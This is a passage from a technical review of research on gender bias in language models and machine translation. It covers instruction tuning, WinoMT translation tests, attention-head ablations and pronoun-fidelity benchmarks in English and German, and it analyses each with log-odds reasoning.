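| Instruct | 27.1 points higher |

The gender balance for each job in the base model's output correlated strongly with that in the corpus, as expected if the model learned the association there. The output also had fewer women than the corpus, which Thaler and colleagues describe as amplification. Part of that gap may come from their counting method, because they classified single sentences in the corpus but whole responses from the model, and discarded responses that mentioned both genders.

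The two tuned versions of OLMo share the base model's original training, so they give much better evidence about the effect of tuning than the comparison in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. Chen, Zhan and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, whose main characters were men in 82 percent of stories, but those two models differ in age, size and training data as well as in tuning. In most occupations, women still go from a minority with the OLMo base model to a majority with the tuned versions. The remaining difference is that the base model had to complete unfinished sentences, while the tuned versions answered questions.

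Tuning did not lift all occupations equally. A rough calculation from the published averages for two groups of jobs shows how uneven it was:

| | Base | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installation and repair | about 9% women | about 30% women |
| Life and social science | about 21% women | about 78% women |

Both shares rose, but the gap between them grew from 12 to 48 percentage points. In log-odds it roughly doubled, from 1.0 to 2.1, so the change is more than the bunching that separates Model A from Model B. In the Instruct version, many more of the people in science were women, while repair work stayed mostly male. Its correlation with the training text also fell, so tuning changed some of the ranking of jobs as well as the level. Whether the result is "less biased" or "more biased" depends on which pair of jobs one compares.

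A smaller piece of evidence also suggests that training data matters. Two of the models that Kazemi and colleagues tested, UlizaLlama3 for Swahili and N-ATLaS for Nigerian languages, started from the same architecture and were adapted in a similar way. When the task changed from survey questions to media, N-ATLaS shifted toward men, like most of the others. UlizaLlama3 was the only one of the eight to shift toward women, and its developers had tuned it on conversations mainly with pregnant women and new mothers. This is consistent with an effect of training data, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

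Training text may distort the world if writers mention only what surprises them. People rarely call a banana yellow, but they do remark on a blue one. If they treat gender the same way, text will contain many mentions of "female carpenters" and "male nurses" but few of "male carpenters" and "female nurses", and a model that learned from such phrases would associate gender with occupation too weakly or even in reverse. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) searched for this pattern with 37 occupation nouns in about 119 billion words of Reddit and 3 billion words of Wikipedia.

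Ju and colleagues found little sign that writers mention a gender more when it is untypical for an occupation. The correlation between untypicality and mentions was 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia. On Reddit, writers instead mentioned gender more in occupations with more women, with a correlation of 0.49. This held for the word "male" (0.42), which fits that idea, but slightly more for "female" (0.50), which contradicts it. Ju and colleagues suggest that writers treat women's occupations as more gendered overall. Their search covered only adjectives attached to the job title, not pronouns or names, which are far more common. Still, it gives no reason to think that phrases like "female carpenter" cancel out much of what a model learns from writers calling carpenters "he".

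### Preferences without gendered words

The models that Belem and colleagues tested showed gender preferences even in sentences without words linked to a gender. Of the 28 models, 22 preferred "We appreciate that he's here" to the same sentence with "she". Tightening the filter on gendered words made little difference. On the shortest of the newly written sentences, it changed the share of neutral results by at most 1.33 percentage points. Neither model size nor the removal of duplicate documents from the training data had a consistent effect. If models only reproduced the links between words and genders in their training text, they should show no preference in such sentences. Belem and colleagues conclude that the preferences may not be a simple effect of the training data.

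That conclusion goes further than the filter allows. Written out, the filter's score δ is

δ(word) = log [P(word, "she") ÷ P(word, "he")] − log [P("she") ÷ P("he")]

The last term corrects for how common the two pronouns are overall, so a word with δ = 0 occurs with "she" and "he" in the same ratio as the pronouns occur in the corpus. If "he" is three times as common as "she", a "neutral" word also appears three times as often near "he". A model that reproduced this ratio would fail the test, which allows a ratio of at most 1.65.

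The filter also checks only the most gendered word in each sentence, so weak links can add up. Five words with δ = 0.3 sum to 1.5, which would multiply the odds of "she" relative to "he" by about 4.5 if the logarithms are natural and the words contribute independently. Belem and colleagues report that most models preferred "she" for "plans adventurous vacations every year", and several of those words could plausibly lean slightly that way. The researchers looked for hidden patterns of this sort but found no obvious ones.

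A greater overall frequency of "he" can't be the whole explanation either. On the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences, all the models favoured "he" by more than 40 percentage points. On the newly written short sentences, MPT 30B favoured "she" by 58 points and OLMo-7B by 48, while OPT 6.7B and Mixtral favoured "he" by 51 and 52. A model's default gender evidently depends on the kind of sentence as well as the profession, and models can have different defaults for the same kind of sentence.

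For the accounts in log-odds, this means adding a term for the rest of the sentence. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, tried to separate the profession from the verb and the noun around it. One of their sentences is "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by", which the model has to finish with "him" or "her". GPT-2 XL gave "him" a share of 47 percent. With "someone" in place of "the chef", the share fell to 35 percent. In log-odds of "her":

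- With "someone": ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35) ≈ +0.62
- With "the chef": ln(0.53 ÷ 0.47) ≈ +0.12
- Pull of "chef" relative to "someone": 0.12 − 0.62 = −0.50

The word "chef" makes "him" more likely, but the rest of the sentence, perhaps the recipe, makes "her" more likely and nearly cancels that effect. The 47 percent on its own would therefore wrongly suggest that the model doesn't associate "chef" with either gender.

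Sabir and Sharma conclude that the profession is the main source of bias, and that verbs and nouns also contribute. Their evidence about verbs and nouns is weaker, because they estimated those contributions by adjusting GPT-2 XL's probabilities with word similarities from separate, older word embeddings. The estimates reflect the embeddings at least as much as the language model, since the verbs leaned female with one embedding (46 percent "him") and male with another (55 percent).

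The measured effect of profession words also depends on the baseline. Across the whole dataset, GPT-J-6B gave "him" 53 percent with the professions in place and 41 percent with "someone" instead, so the professions seem to push the model toward men. But with "person" the figure was 65 percent, and compared with that, the same professions seem to push it toward women. No English word for a human being is guaranteed to be neutral for a model. Comparing two professions in the same sentence, as OccuGender does, avoids this problem.

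## Whether translation follows a stated gender

English can mention a librarian without revealing the person's gender, but Italian usually has to use "il bibliotecario" for a man or "la bibliotecaria" for a woman. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the pronoun shows that "la bibliotecaria" is correct. Translation therefore makes a model mark gender on the profession word itself, where its default gender for that profession can conflict with the stated one. A translation model can seldom avoid this choice, whereas a model continuing an English story can write "they" or repeat "the librarian".

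Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, turned this into the WinoMT test, which uses all 3,888 sentences of Winogender and WinoBias. The model translates each sentence, word-alignment software finds the translation of "librarian", and a grammatical analyzer identifies its gender. The test needs no reference translations, so new languages are easy to add. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020), for example, added Czech and Polish. The commercial systems of 2019 did badly. Google Translate got the gender right in 53.1 percent of sentences for Spanish and 39.6 percent for Italian.

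In March 2026, Manna and colleagues added a neutral version with "they" in place of "he" or "she", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". These sentences have no right answer, so the researchers count the masculine and feminine forms in the translations, and the split is the model's Prior Bias. They leave out translations in which the software finds no gender.

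### Three related models in Italian

The March study compares three models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama2 is a general-purpose base model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama2 trained further on ordinary text and on texts paired with their translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase instruction-tuned on translation tasks.

| English to Italian | Llama2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
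| Accuracy, all WinoMT sentences | 48.9% | 47.4% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy, pro-stereotypical | 64.8% | 65.2% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy, anti-stereotypical | 40.1% | 36.6% | 49.7% |
| Minimal Pair Accuracy (both members right) | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Masculine forms with "they" | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

Llama2 gets the gender right about half the time, but it gets both members right in only about one pair in eight. TowerInstruct's accuracies on the two halves are 75.9 and 49.7 percent, so its share of pairs with both members right (MPA) must be between 25.6 percent (75.9 + 49.7 − 100) and 49.7 percent. Its measured MPA is 36.7 percent, near the middle of that range.

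With all three numbers, we can also work out how the other pairs failed. The two accuracies, P and A, each include every pair with both members right, so:

pairs with exactly one member right = P + A − 2 × MPA

This gives 78.7 percent for Llama2 and 52.2 percent for TowerInstruct. The model presumably ignored the pronoun in most of these pairs. In some, the software will instead have found no gender in one of the translations, so the figures are upper estimates.

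Llama2 was much less accurate with "she" than with "he". For stereotypically male professions, it was right 90.2 percent of the time with "he" and 9.9 percent with "she". For stereotypically female ones, it was right 70.2 percent of the time with "he" and 39.5 percent with "she". A model that only followed stereotypes would have done much better on female professions with "she", so Llama2 must also favor the masculine in general. In log-odds terms, the stereotype adds to this preference for a mechanic and works against it for a nurse, so "she" needs a larger effect to produce a feminine translation for a mechanic. Llama2 and TowerBase never wrote "la meccanica" for a female mechanic. Llama2 solved about 19 percent of the pairs with stereotypically female professions and 7 percent of those with male ones, while TowerInstruct solved about 37 and 36 percent, respectively.

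On the full test, TowerInstruct was more accurate than Llama2 for women (52.0 percent versus 23.3 percent) but less accurate for men (72.9 percent versus 80.8 percent). It also used fewer masculine forms with "they". Instruction tuning may help by weakening the masculine default, since that alone would produce more errors on men and fewer on women.

Model size doesn't seem to be the most important factor here. In a 2025 test by Manna and colleagues, NLLB-200, a translation model with 600 million parameters, solved 30.2 percent of the pairs. The older translation model mBART solved 38.5 percent, slightly more than TowerInstruct.

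### When the cue is closer to the noun

A model that writes "il bibliotecario" for a woman may have failed to link "she" to the librarian, or it may have made the link and used the masculine anyway. German source sentences help separate these explanations because German nouns for professions usually mark gender. "Die Managerin" can only refer to a woman, so the model doesn't need to resolve a pronoun.

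*Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) tested six systems on 288 such sentences. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, kept the stated gender in 95.8 percent of translations into Spanish and 75.5 percent into Italian. Google Translate kept it in 66.8 and 52.0 percent, and in one case translated "die Managerin" as the masculine "el gerente". Some of the apparent errors are measurement error, because the alignment software had trouble with German sentence structure and the accuracy figures count a noun as wrong when no gender was detected. Still, mistakes like "el gerente" show that a system can lose a gender even when it is part of the word being translated.

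Difficulty linking the pronoun to the profession probably contributes to the errors too. Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before the professions of women in WinoMT and "handsome" before those of men. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5 percent for Spanish and from 37.7 to 48.9 percent for Russian. The adjectives are weaker evidence of gender than "she" or "he", but they come right before the profession, so the system didn't have to link them to it from elsewhere in the sentence.

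Prompting can also help. In *The power of Prompts* (2024), a prompt with five invented anti-stereotypical examples and an instruction to work step by step raised a language model's WinoMT score by 12.4 points for Catalan and 11.7 for Spanish. But the examples also featured more women than usual, which could have pushed the model toward feminine forms in general. Scores on minimal pairs would distinguish this effect from better use of the pronoun.

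### Overriding a default without losing it

In November 2026, Manna and colleagues extended the comparison to four languages and to Gemma2, a 9-billion-parameter base model from Google. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus are translation models built on Gemma2. Each table cell gives MPA, then the masculine share with "they".

| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2 | 12.9% / 85.8% | 16.4% / 85.6% | 15.5% / 81.4% | 20.4% / 87.3% |
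| TowerInstruct | 33.3% / 76.3% | 43.6% / 77.7% | 37.9% / 73.3% | 46.5% / 77.2% |
| Gemma2 | 10.2% / 85.7% | 20.4% / 87.4% | 10.4% / 83.7% | 23.9% / 86.1% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% / 78.1% | 72.2% / 73.4% | 55.8% / 73.0% | 68.1% / 69.1% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% / 89.1% | 87.0% / 92.8% | 70.5% / 90.6% | 79.9% / 89.4% |

TowerPlus follows the pronoun best in every language and also uses the masculine most often when there is no gendered pronoun, so learning to follow pronouns doesn't require the weaker masculine default seen in TowerInstruct. GemmaX2 started from the same base model as TowerPlus and also improved on pairs, but its masculine default shrank.

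The log-odds accounts explain how this is possible. Let d be the log-odds of the feminine form with "they", and suppose for simplicity that "she" adds c and "he" subtracts c. If the model always writes the more probable form, then:

- With "they", it writes the masculine whenever d is negative.
- With "she", it writes the feminine only if d + c is positive.
- With "he", it writes the masculine only if d − c is negative.

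A model translates both members of the pair correctly only if c is larger than the size of d. A model with d = −0.5 and c = 0.3 has a mild default but still gets "she" wrong, because the total is −0.2. A model with d = −2 and c = 5 has a much stronger default but gets both right. Training can therefore improve MPA by increasing the pronoun's effect, weakening the default, or both. TowerPlus is the clearest example of a model that still has its default but mostly overrides it.

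Prior Bias doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers the masculine. The models in this experiment always produced their preferred translation, without random sampling, so 92.8 percent means that the masculine was the preferred choice in 92.8 percent of the sentences, however slight or strong the preference. TowerPlus defaults to the masculine in more sentences than Gemma2 does, but these figures don't show whether its preference is stronger in any given sentence.

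A masculine default is also different from a stereotype. Half of the professions in the pairs are stereotypically female, such as nurse and housekeeper. Even if all the feminine forms that TowerPlus produced in Spanish with "they" were for these professions, it used the masculine for about 86 percent of them. Its default seems to depend very little on the profession, so in that respect TowerPlus may have decoupled gender from professions more than GemmaX2 has. Spanish and Italian also conventionally use the masculine when a person's gender is unknown, so some of the default may reflect that convention rather than indicate that the person is a man.

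Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) found the same separation with a different method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence from two older translation models, OPUS-MT and M2M100, which also showed how consistently each model chose a gender. For "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair", OPUS-MT always made the mechanic masculine in Spanish, French, Russian and Ukrainian. When "she" replaced "they", 43 of the 128 Spanish translations made the mechanic feminine.

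The researchers then applied a debiasing method that makes the model's representations of profession words neutral between the genders. In Spanish, the number of feminine translations with "she" rose to 55, but all translations with "they" remained masculine. In Ukrainian, the number of feminine translations with "she" rose from 72 to 128, but every translation with "they" also became feminine. The method seems to have reversed the default gender in Ukrainian, which also produces more feminine translations with "she" but is not obviously an improvement.

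Across the whole test, a model should vary its translations more when the source says "they" than when it states a gender. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found this pattern in the original models for Ukrainian and Russian but not for Spanish and French, even though the Spanish and French models followed stated genders better. Their measure of variation covers the meaning of the whole sentence, not just gender.

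The differences between languages in the table may partly reflect labelling errors. All three tuned models score lowest in Italian and second lowest in French, which both shorten the article to "l'" before a vowel and so hide the gender. "L'analista" is a correct Italian translation for an analyst of either gender, but software that detects no gender there counts it as an error. Stanovsky and colleagues listed this problem in 2019, along with nouns that have only one form, such as the Spanish "sastre" (tailor). Their automatic labels agreed with human judgments in 87 percent of cases, close to the 90 percent agreement between human annotators. But a pair fails if either label is wrong, so labelling errors affect MPA more than plain accuracy.

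The models are also small, at 7 and 9 billion parameters. Manna and colleagues chose these sizes partly because of limited computing power, and a larger model might do better. However, they show a pair that ChatGPT failed in July 2026, when it translated "housekeeper" as "la governante" with both "he" and "she". One example is weak evidence, and this one is somewhat unfair because the masculine form, "il governante", normally means a ruler.

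### Switching off attention heads

Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so they are an obvious place to look for how "she" leads to "la bibliotecaria". A head's attention weight indicates how much it draws on a given word. In the March study, one head in layer 15 gave "she" a weight of 0.11 in Llama2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct while the model wrote the profession. The weight was at most 0.04 while the model wrote the word for the other person in the sentence, so the head was selective. Yet TowerBase was no better than Llama2 at following pronouns, so more attention to the pronoun evidently doesn't guarantee that the pronoun affects the translation.

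The November study therefore intervened on the heads of the three tuned models:

1. Take the pairs that a model translates correctly, and keep those in which it gives the right article a higher probability than the wrong one.
2. Rank all heads by their average attention to the pronoun while the model writes the article and the profession, with separate rankings for "he" and "she".
3. Set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero, removing more and more of them up to a total of 20.
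4. After each removal, compare the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as "il" and "la".
5. Repeat the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen heads.

The researchers had to leave out German because its articles are ambiguous ("der" can be masculine or feminine, depending on the case). The article's gender is a good stand-in for the noun's, since the two matched in at least 97 percent of the translations the researchers could check.

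The table shows how often the model's preferred article changed gender, at the point where removing further heads began to make little difference.

| Model and language | Heads removed | "She": feminine to masculine | "He": masculine to feminine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TowerInstruct, Italian | 4 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| TowerInstruct, French | 5 | 79.1% | 4.3% |
| TowerInstruct, Spanish | 6 | 74.7% | 6.2% |
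| GemmaX2, Italian | 12 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| GemmaX2, French | 17 | 51.9% | 8.1% |
| GemmaX2, Spanish | 17 | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| TowerPlus, Italian | 7 | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| TowerPlus, French | 16 | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| TowerPlus, Spanish | 15 | 19.2% | 0.6% |

Removing 0.4 percent of TowerInstruct's 1,024 attention heads, or about four, turned three quarters of its correct Italian feminine forms into masculine ones. Removing up to 20 random heads left the probabilities largely unchanged.

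Manna and colleagues interpret this as a correction mechanism, in which the models start from a masculine default and a feminine pronoun corrects it. A masculine pronoun only confirms what the models would have written anyway, so blocking it changes little.

If that is right, a model without these heads should go back to the gender it uses with "they". TowerInstruct fits this well, since 74 to 79 percent of its "she" sentences turned masculine and its masculine share with "they" is 73 to 78 percent in the same languages. TowerPlus doesn't fit, because it uses the masculine about 90 percent of the time with "they", but only 19 to 28 percent of its "she" sentences changed. That gap is too large to ignore, although the comparison is loose because the experiment covers only pairs that the model had solved.

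If removing the heads erased the pronoun completely, the model would process the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence identically and give both the same article. The article would then change in exactly one sentence of each pair, so the flip rates in the two columns would sum to 100 percent. They sum to 81–84 percent for TowerInstruct, 56–60 percent for GemmaX2 and only 20–29 percent for TowerPlus. This comparison is approximate, since the heads removed for "he" and "she" may differ. But it suggests that in TowerPlus most of the information about the pronoun bypasses the removed heads, and Manna and colleagues note that their ranking misses heads that receive it indirectly.

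In GemmaX2, how often the translation changes a stated gender depends heavily on the profession. In Italian, 69.8 percent of women in stereotypically male professions were translated as masculine, compared with 31.3 percent of those in stereotypically female ones. Men's gender changed in 15.6 percent of cases when the profession was stereotypically female and never when it was stereotypically male. GemmaX2 therefore falls back on a general masculine lean combined with a stored association between profession and gender. TowerPlus shows hardly any such difference for women (26.1 and 28.8 percent), which fits the evidence that its default is much the same for every profession.

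The effect on men might also be small because the information in "he" travels through different heads, or through many at once, which Manna and colleagues say they can't rule out. One could test the two explanations on sentences that a model translates with a feminine form when the pronoun is "they". There, "he" has to change the default to masculine, so removing the heads that carry "he" should change many translations. The 15.6 percent for GemmaX2 suggests that it would, but stereotypically female professions are only a rough substitute for sentences with a feminine default.

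The random control could also be stricter. Most random heads probably do little when the model produces an article. Removing any heads that are active then might disrupt the model and make it default to the more common masculine form. A better control would remove heads that attend strongly to some other word. On balance, the correction reading seems right for TowerInstruct but incomplete for the two models built on Gemma2.

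### When the source language has no gender

Basque has no grammatical gender, and even its personal pronouns are the same for men and women. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, translated WinoMT into Basque and corrected the result by hand. Sentences that had differed only in "he" or "she" became identical, and removing the duplicates left 1,827. These sentences state no gender, so a model translating them into Spanish or French uses its default gender. The test therefore can't show whether a model would follow a stated gender.

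Murillo and colleagues compared the gender split for each occupation in the models' translations with official employment figures for the Basque Country. The correlation was 0.487 in Spanish and 0.424 in French for GPT-5, and 0.191 and 0.166 for Claude 4 Sonnet. In Spanish, the employment figures therefore account for about 24 percent of the variation between occupations in GPT-5's translations and under 4 percent in Claude's (the squared correlations). The 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 had a correlation only slightly lower than GPT-5's in Spanish, at 0.440, and slightly higher in French.

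GPT-5 matches the real workforce more closely, but its default gender also depends more on the profession. All the systems used the masculine too often, so Claude's low correlation doesn't mean that it treats men and women evenly. Claude was among the three systems that deviated most from the workforce when translating "housekeeper" into Spanish.

Women are 96.5 percent of housekeepers in the Basque figures. On average, the systems used the masculine in roughly 85 percent of Spanish translations, about 24 times men's share of the occupation. This ratio can get larger the fewer men an occupation has, so it exaggerates the contrast between housekeepers and, say, hairdressers. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several systems consistently made more feminine than the workforce, and only by 16 to 18 percent.

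Claude 4 Sonnet also extracted the occupations from every system's translations, including its own. Its extractions were 95.5 percent accurate in a manual check of 100 sentences, so this dual role is unlikely to explain the large differences between systems.

Murillo and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, into Basque, with FLORES+Gender, a set of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences in masculine and feminine versions. Basque doesn't mark the gender, so they could only check whether translation quality differed between the two versions, and it mostly didn't. The largest average difference was 1.5 points on chrF++, a standard score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, and NLLB-200 translated the feminine sentences better.

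## Errors when a second person has a different pronoun

Each WinoMT sentence contains only one pronoun, so a translation model never has to choose between two. Text about two people often gives each of them a pronoun, and a model that continues the text has to reuse the right one. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, call this task pronoun fidelity. Their test items have up to three parts:

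1. An introduction gives one person a pronoun: "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full."
2. Between zero and five distractors describe somebody else, who has a different pronoun, as in "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early."
3. The last sentence has a blank that can only refer to the first person: "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns."

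The right answer is "her", however many sentences about the taxpayer come in between.

The dataset, RUFF, uses the 60 occupations from Winogender and four pronoun sets: "he", "she", singular "they" and "xe". Each occupation has a final sentence for each of three grammatical forms (subject, object and possessive), and each form has ten possible introductions. That makes 60 × 3 × 10 × 4 = 7,200 items without distractors. Adding one distractor multiplies this number by 12, because there are four suitable sentences and three unused pronouns. The full set has over 5 million items. The researchers tested models on three samples of 2,160 items for each number of distractors.

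The introductions and distractors are about topics such as hunger, sleep and mood, so they suit any occupation and give little hint of gender. Only the first distractor mentions the taxpayer by role, and later ones use the pronoun alone, as in "Their sleep had been fitful". With five distractors, the accountant's pronoun appears once and the taxpayer's five times. Adding distractors thus increases both the distance from the introduction and the frequency of the wrong pronoun.

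People find the task very easy. One of the researchers and another annotator each filled in 600 items and made only one mistake, an accuracy of 99.8 percent. Two people are a small sample, and one of them helped design the test, but other fluent readers probably wouldn't do much worse.

### Accuracy with and without distractors

Gautam and colleagues tested 37 models, all from 2023 or earlier, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Most were one of two types. Decoder-only models, such as Llama 2, predict each word from the words before it, as nearly all current chatbots do. Encoder-only models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. For both types, the researchers filled the blank with each of the four pronouns in turn and took the most probable version as the model's answer, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

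When given only the final sentence, every model chose "he" forms most often. Adding the introduction overrode much of this preference. Without distractors, MosaicBERT, an encoder-only model with 137 million parameters, reached 95 percent accuracy. RoBERTa-base reached 86 percent, slightly more than the 83 percent of OPT-66B, a decoder-only model over 500 times the size of RoBERTa-base. Even without distractors, the models reused "he" more reliably than "she", and "she" more reliably than "they" or "xe".

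Adding one distractor sentence, about a second person with a different pronoun, lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Decoder-only models got steadily worse with more distractors. With five, Llama-2-70B, the largest model tested, scored only 37 percent. Encoder-only models did worst with one distractor and partly recovered with more. MosaicBERT still scored 87 percent with five.

Gautam and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Encoder-only models can use the text both before and after a word to connect the two mentions of the accountant, and training on next-word prediction may make decoder-only models more likely to repeat recent words. They didn't test either explanation. The scoring method also differed between the two types. Encoder-only models rate each word using the rest of the sentence, which may account for part of the gap.

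### Repeated pronouns and returns to the default

A wrong answer can come from the taxpayer's pronoun or from the model's own preference. The researchers separated the two as follows:

1. Show the model only the final sentence and record its choice. Suppose that it picks "his" for the accountant.
2. Add the introduction and the distractors, and keep the items that the model now gets wrong.
3. Set aside the items in which the taxpayer's pronoun matches the choice from step 1. If the taxpayer is also "he", the answer "his" could come from either source.
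4. Sort the remaining errors. In the example above, "their" repeats the distractor, "his" returns to the context-free choice, and "xyr" does neither.

Between 74 and 93 percent of the unambiguous errors either repeated the distractor pronoun or returned to the model's context-free choice. Random errors would do so up to 67 percent of the time, because at most two of the three wrong pronouns fit these categories. The figures for repetition alone are stronger evidence that the errors were not random. In decoder-only models, the share of errors that repeated the distractor rose with each added sentence and levelled off just below 85 percent, compared with 33 percent for random errors.

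In encoder-only models, by contrast, repetitions made up a smaller share of errors as distractors were added, and returns to the context-free choice made up a larger share. For BERT-large, these returns were the most common error once there were two distractors. But these are shares of each model's errors, and the number of errors differs a lot between models. Suppose that 85 percent of Llama-2-70B's errors with five distractors were repetitions. Since it got 63 percent of the items wrong, about 54 percent of all its answers would repeat the other person's pronoun, and about 9 percent would be wrong in some other way. MosaicBERT got only 13 percent of the items wrong. An encoder-only model can therefore have a much higher share of errors that return to the context-free choice without making them much more often.

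Gautam and colleagues call it a bias error when a model returns to the pronoun it chooses without context, but a general preference for "he" would also produce this error, without any stereotype. The pronoun chosen without context can also depend on the rest of the final sentence, including the mention of tax returns.

Setting aside the ambiguous items makes the categories clean, but it removes the cases in which the two pulls reinforce each other. In the log-odds accounts, suppose that the accountant is "she" and the taxpayer is "he":

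log-odds of "she" = d + c − r

Here d is the default, c is the pull of the accountant's own pronoun, and r is the pull of the taxpayer's. With d = −1.1, c = 3 and r = 2.5, the total is −0.6 and the model wrongly writes "he". Without the taxpayer the total would be +1.9, and without the default it would be +0.5, so the model would be right in both cases. The error needs both the default and the taxpayer's pronoun, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. The models mostly preferred "he" without context, so the items set aside are largely those with a "he" distractor, where this error is most likely. Trinley and colleagues later looked inside newer models and found that the stated pronoun, the latest pronoun and the stereotype all affected the same items.

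### Newer models and a third kind of error

Trinley and colleagues also measured the accuracy of ten instruction-tuned models from 2024 and 2025 on RUFF items, leaving out "xe", so guessing would score 33 percent. The last three columns of the table show the one-distractor results separately for each correct pronoun.

| Model | No distractor | One distractor | "He" correct | "She" correct | "They" correct |
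| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.4% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 62.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94.2% | 74.2% | 78.6% | 86.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.2% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% |

The drop averaged about 20 points across all ten models, ranging from 8 for OLMo-2-13B to 42 for Llama-3.1-70B. This average isn't directly comparable with the earlier 34 points, because these models chose from three pronouns in a multiple-choice prompt. Larger models did not always do better with a distractor. The larger Llama did slightly worse than the smaller one, and Gemma-2-27B did worse than Gemma-2-9B (80.4 percent).

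The two main kinds of error, repetition and bias, don't explain the breakdown by pronoun very well. When "they" is correct, the distractor is always "he" or "she", so a model that tends to repeat the distractor would do badly. Llama-3.1-8B got 97 percent of these items right, but at most a third of the others. Apparently it answers "they" most of the time once a second person is present, although without context it chose "they" for only six of the 60 occupations. OLMo-2-7B seems to do the same with "he", even though its context-free choice was "she" for nearly every occupation. A model's default pronoun can evidently change when the text gets longer, so an error that looks like neither repetition nor bias may still come from a default.

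Accuracy also depends on the pronoun's grammatical form. With one distractor, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-72B got every subject pronoun right but only 49 and 70 percent of object pronouns, compared with 84 and 93 percent of object pronouns without a distractor. These two models can evidently keep two people's pronouns apart, at least in the easier sentences, which is not apparent from their overall scores of 74 and 82 percent. In 2026, Gautam reported in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* that teaching models to reason through problems improves their accuracy on average, but that accuracy still falls when a distractor appears.

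### German repeats the cue next to the blank

In English, only the introduction shows that the accountant is "she". In German, the article and the noun usually show it too, as in "die Tierärztin" (a female vet). *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, May 2026) extended the test to German, with the same 60 occupations and over 7 million items. It used the masculine "er", the feminine "sie" and two newer gender-neutral pronouns, "xier" and "en", with matching gender-neutral articles and nouns. Three native speakers correctly answered all of the 600 items they checked.

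The final sentence of a German item repeats the marked noun, as in "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" ("The vet said that ___ doesn't work at weekends"). A model could therefore choose "sie" without using anything before this sentence. All seven models did almost perfectly on "er" and "sie" when given only the final sentence. They almost never produced "xier" or "en" without an introduction, but did much better when the introduction used the pronoun.

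Distractors still lowered accuracy sharply. Across all the models and zero to five distractors, accuracy averaged 66.5 percent for "er" and 63.2 percent for "sie". If accuracy is close to 100 percent without distractors, it must average about 60 and 56 percent with one to five. Forgetting the introduction can't explain these errors, because the noun in the last sentence still gives the gender. The other person's pronoun must be interfering with a cue the model follows almost perfectly when nothing comes before it.

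Most of the errors repeated the distractor:

| Share of errors that repeat the distractor | One distractor | Two | Five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GBERT-base (encoder-only) | 86% | 95% | 83% |
| GBERT-large (encoder-only) | 86% | 87% | 79% |
| mBERT (encoder-only) | 86% | 86% | 82% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (encoder-only) | 81% | 93% | 84% |
| SauerkrautLM-8B (decoder-only) | 57% | 66% | 70% |
| SauerkrautLM-70B (decoder-only) | 75% | 83% | 85% |
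| Llama-3.3-70B (decoder-only) | 72% | 80% | 84% |

As in English, repetition becomes more common in decoder-only models as distractors accumulate. But the encoder-only models switch to default errors less than they do in English. Grammar probably explains much of this difference. A German model's context-free choice for "die Tierärztin" is already "sie", so returning to it gives the right answer. For items with "er" or "sie", this leaves few errors other than repetition.

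Mewes and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between "er", "sie" and "xier", whereas English models did better with "he" than with "she". The exception was "en", with an accuracy of 23.5 percent. They suspect that models have trouble recognizing it as a pronoun because "-en" is a common German word ending.

They also ranked the occupations by how often models wrongly gave them a masculine or feminine pronoun. In the accusative case, models most often made the error of using "ihn" ("him") for chefs and hairdressers, among others, and "sie" ("her") for stockbrokers and cashiers, among others. The results for hairdressers and stockbrokers go against the usual stereotypes. The rankings also changed with the grammatical case. If the errors came from a stored association with the profession word, a model that leans masculine for chefs in one case should tend to do so in the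 others, but none of the correlations between cases was significant. Rankings from different models were also only weakly related, except for some pairs with closely related architectures. Even the rankings from SauerkrautLM-8B and SauerkrautLM-70B had little in common.

Mewes and colleagues conclude that stereotyping is weak in this setting and that explicit gender marking reduces it. These conclusions are plausible, but the design can't establish them, because each occupation has only one final sentence per grammatical case, so a change of case also changes the sentence. If the wording of single sentences strongly affects the results, the rankings would be unstable even in a model with consistent stereotypes.

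### Shortcuts and natural text

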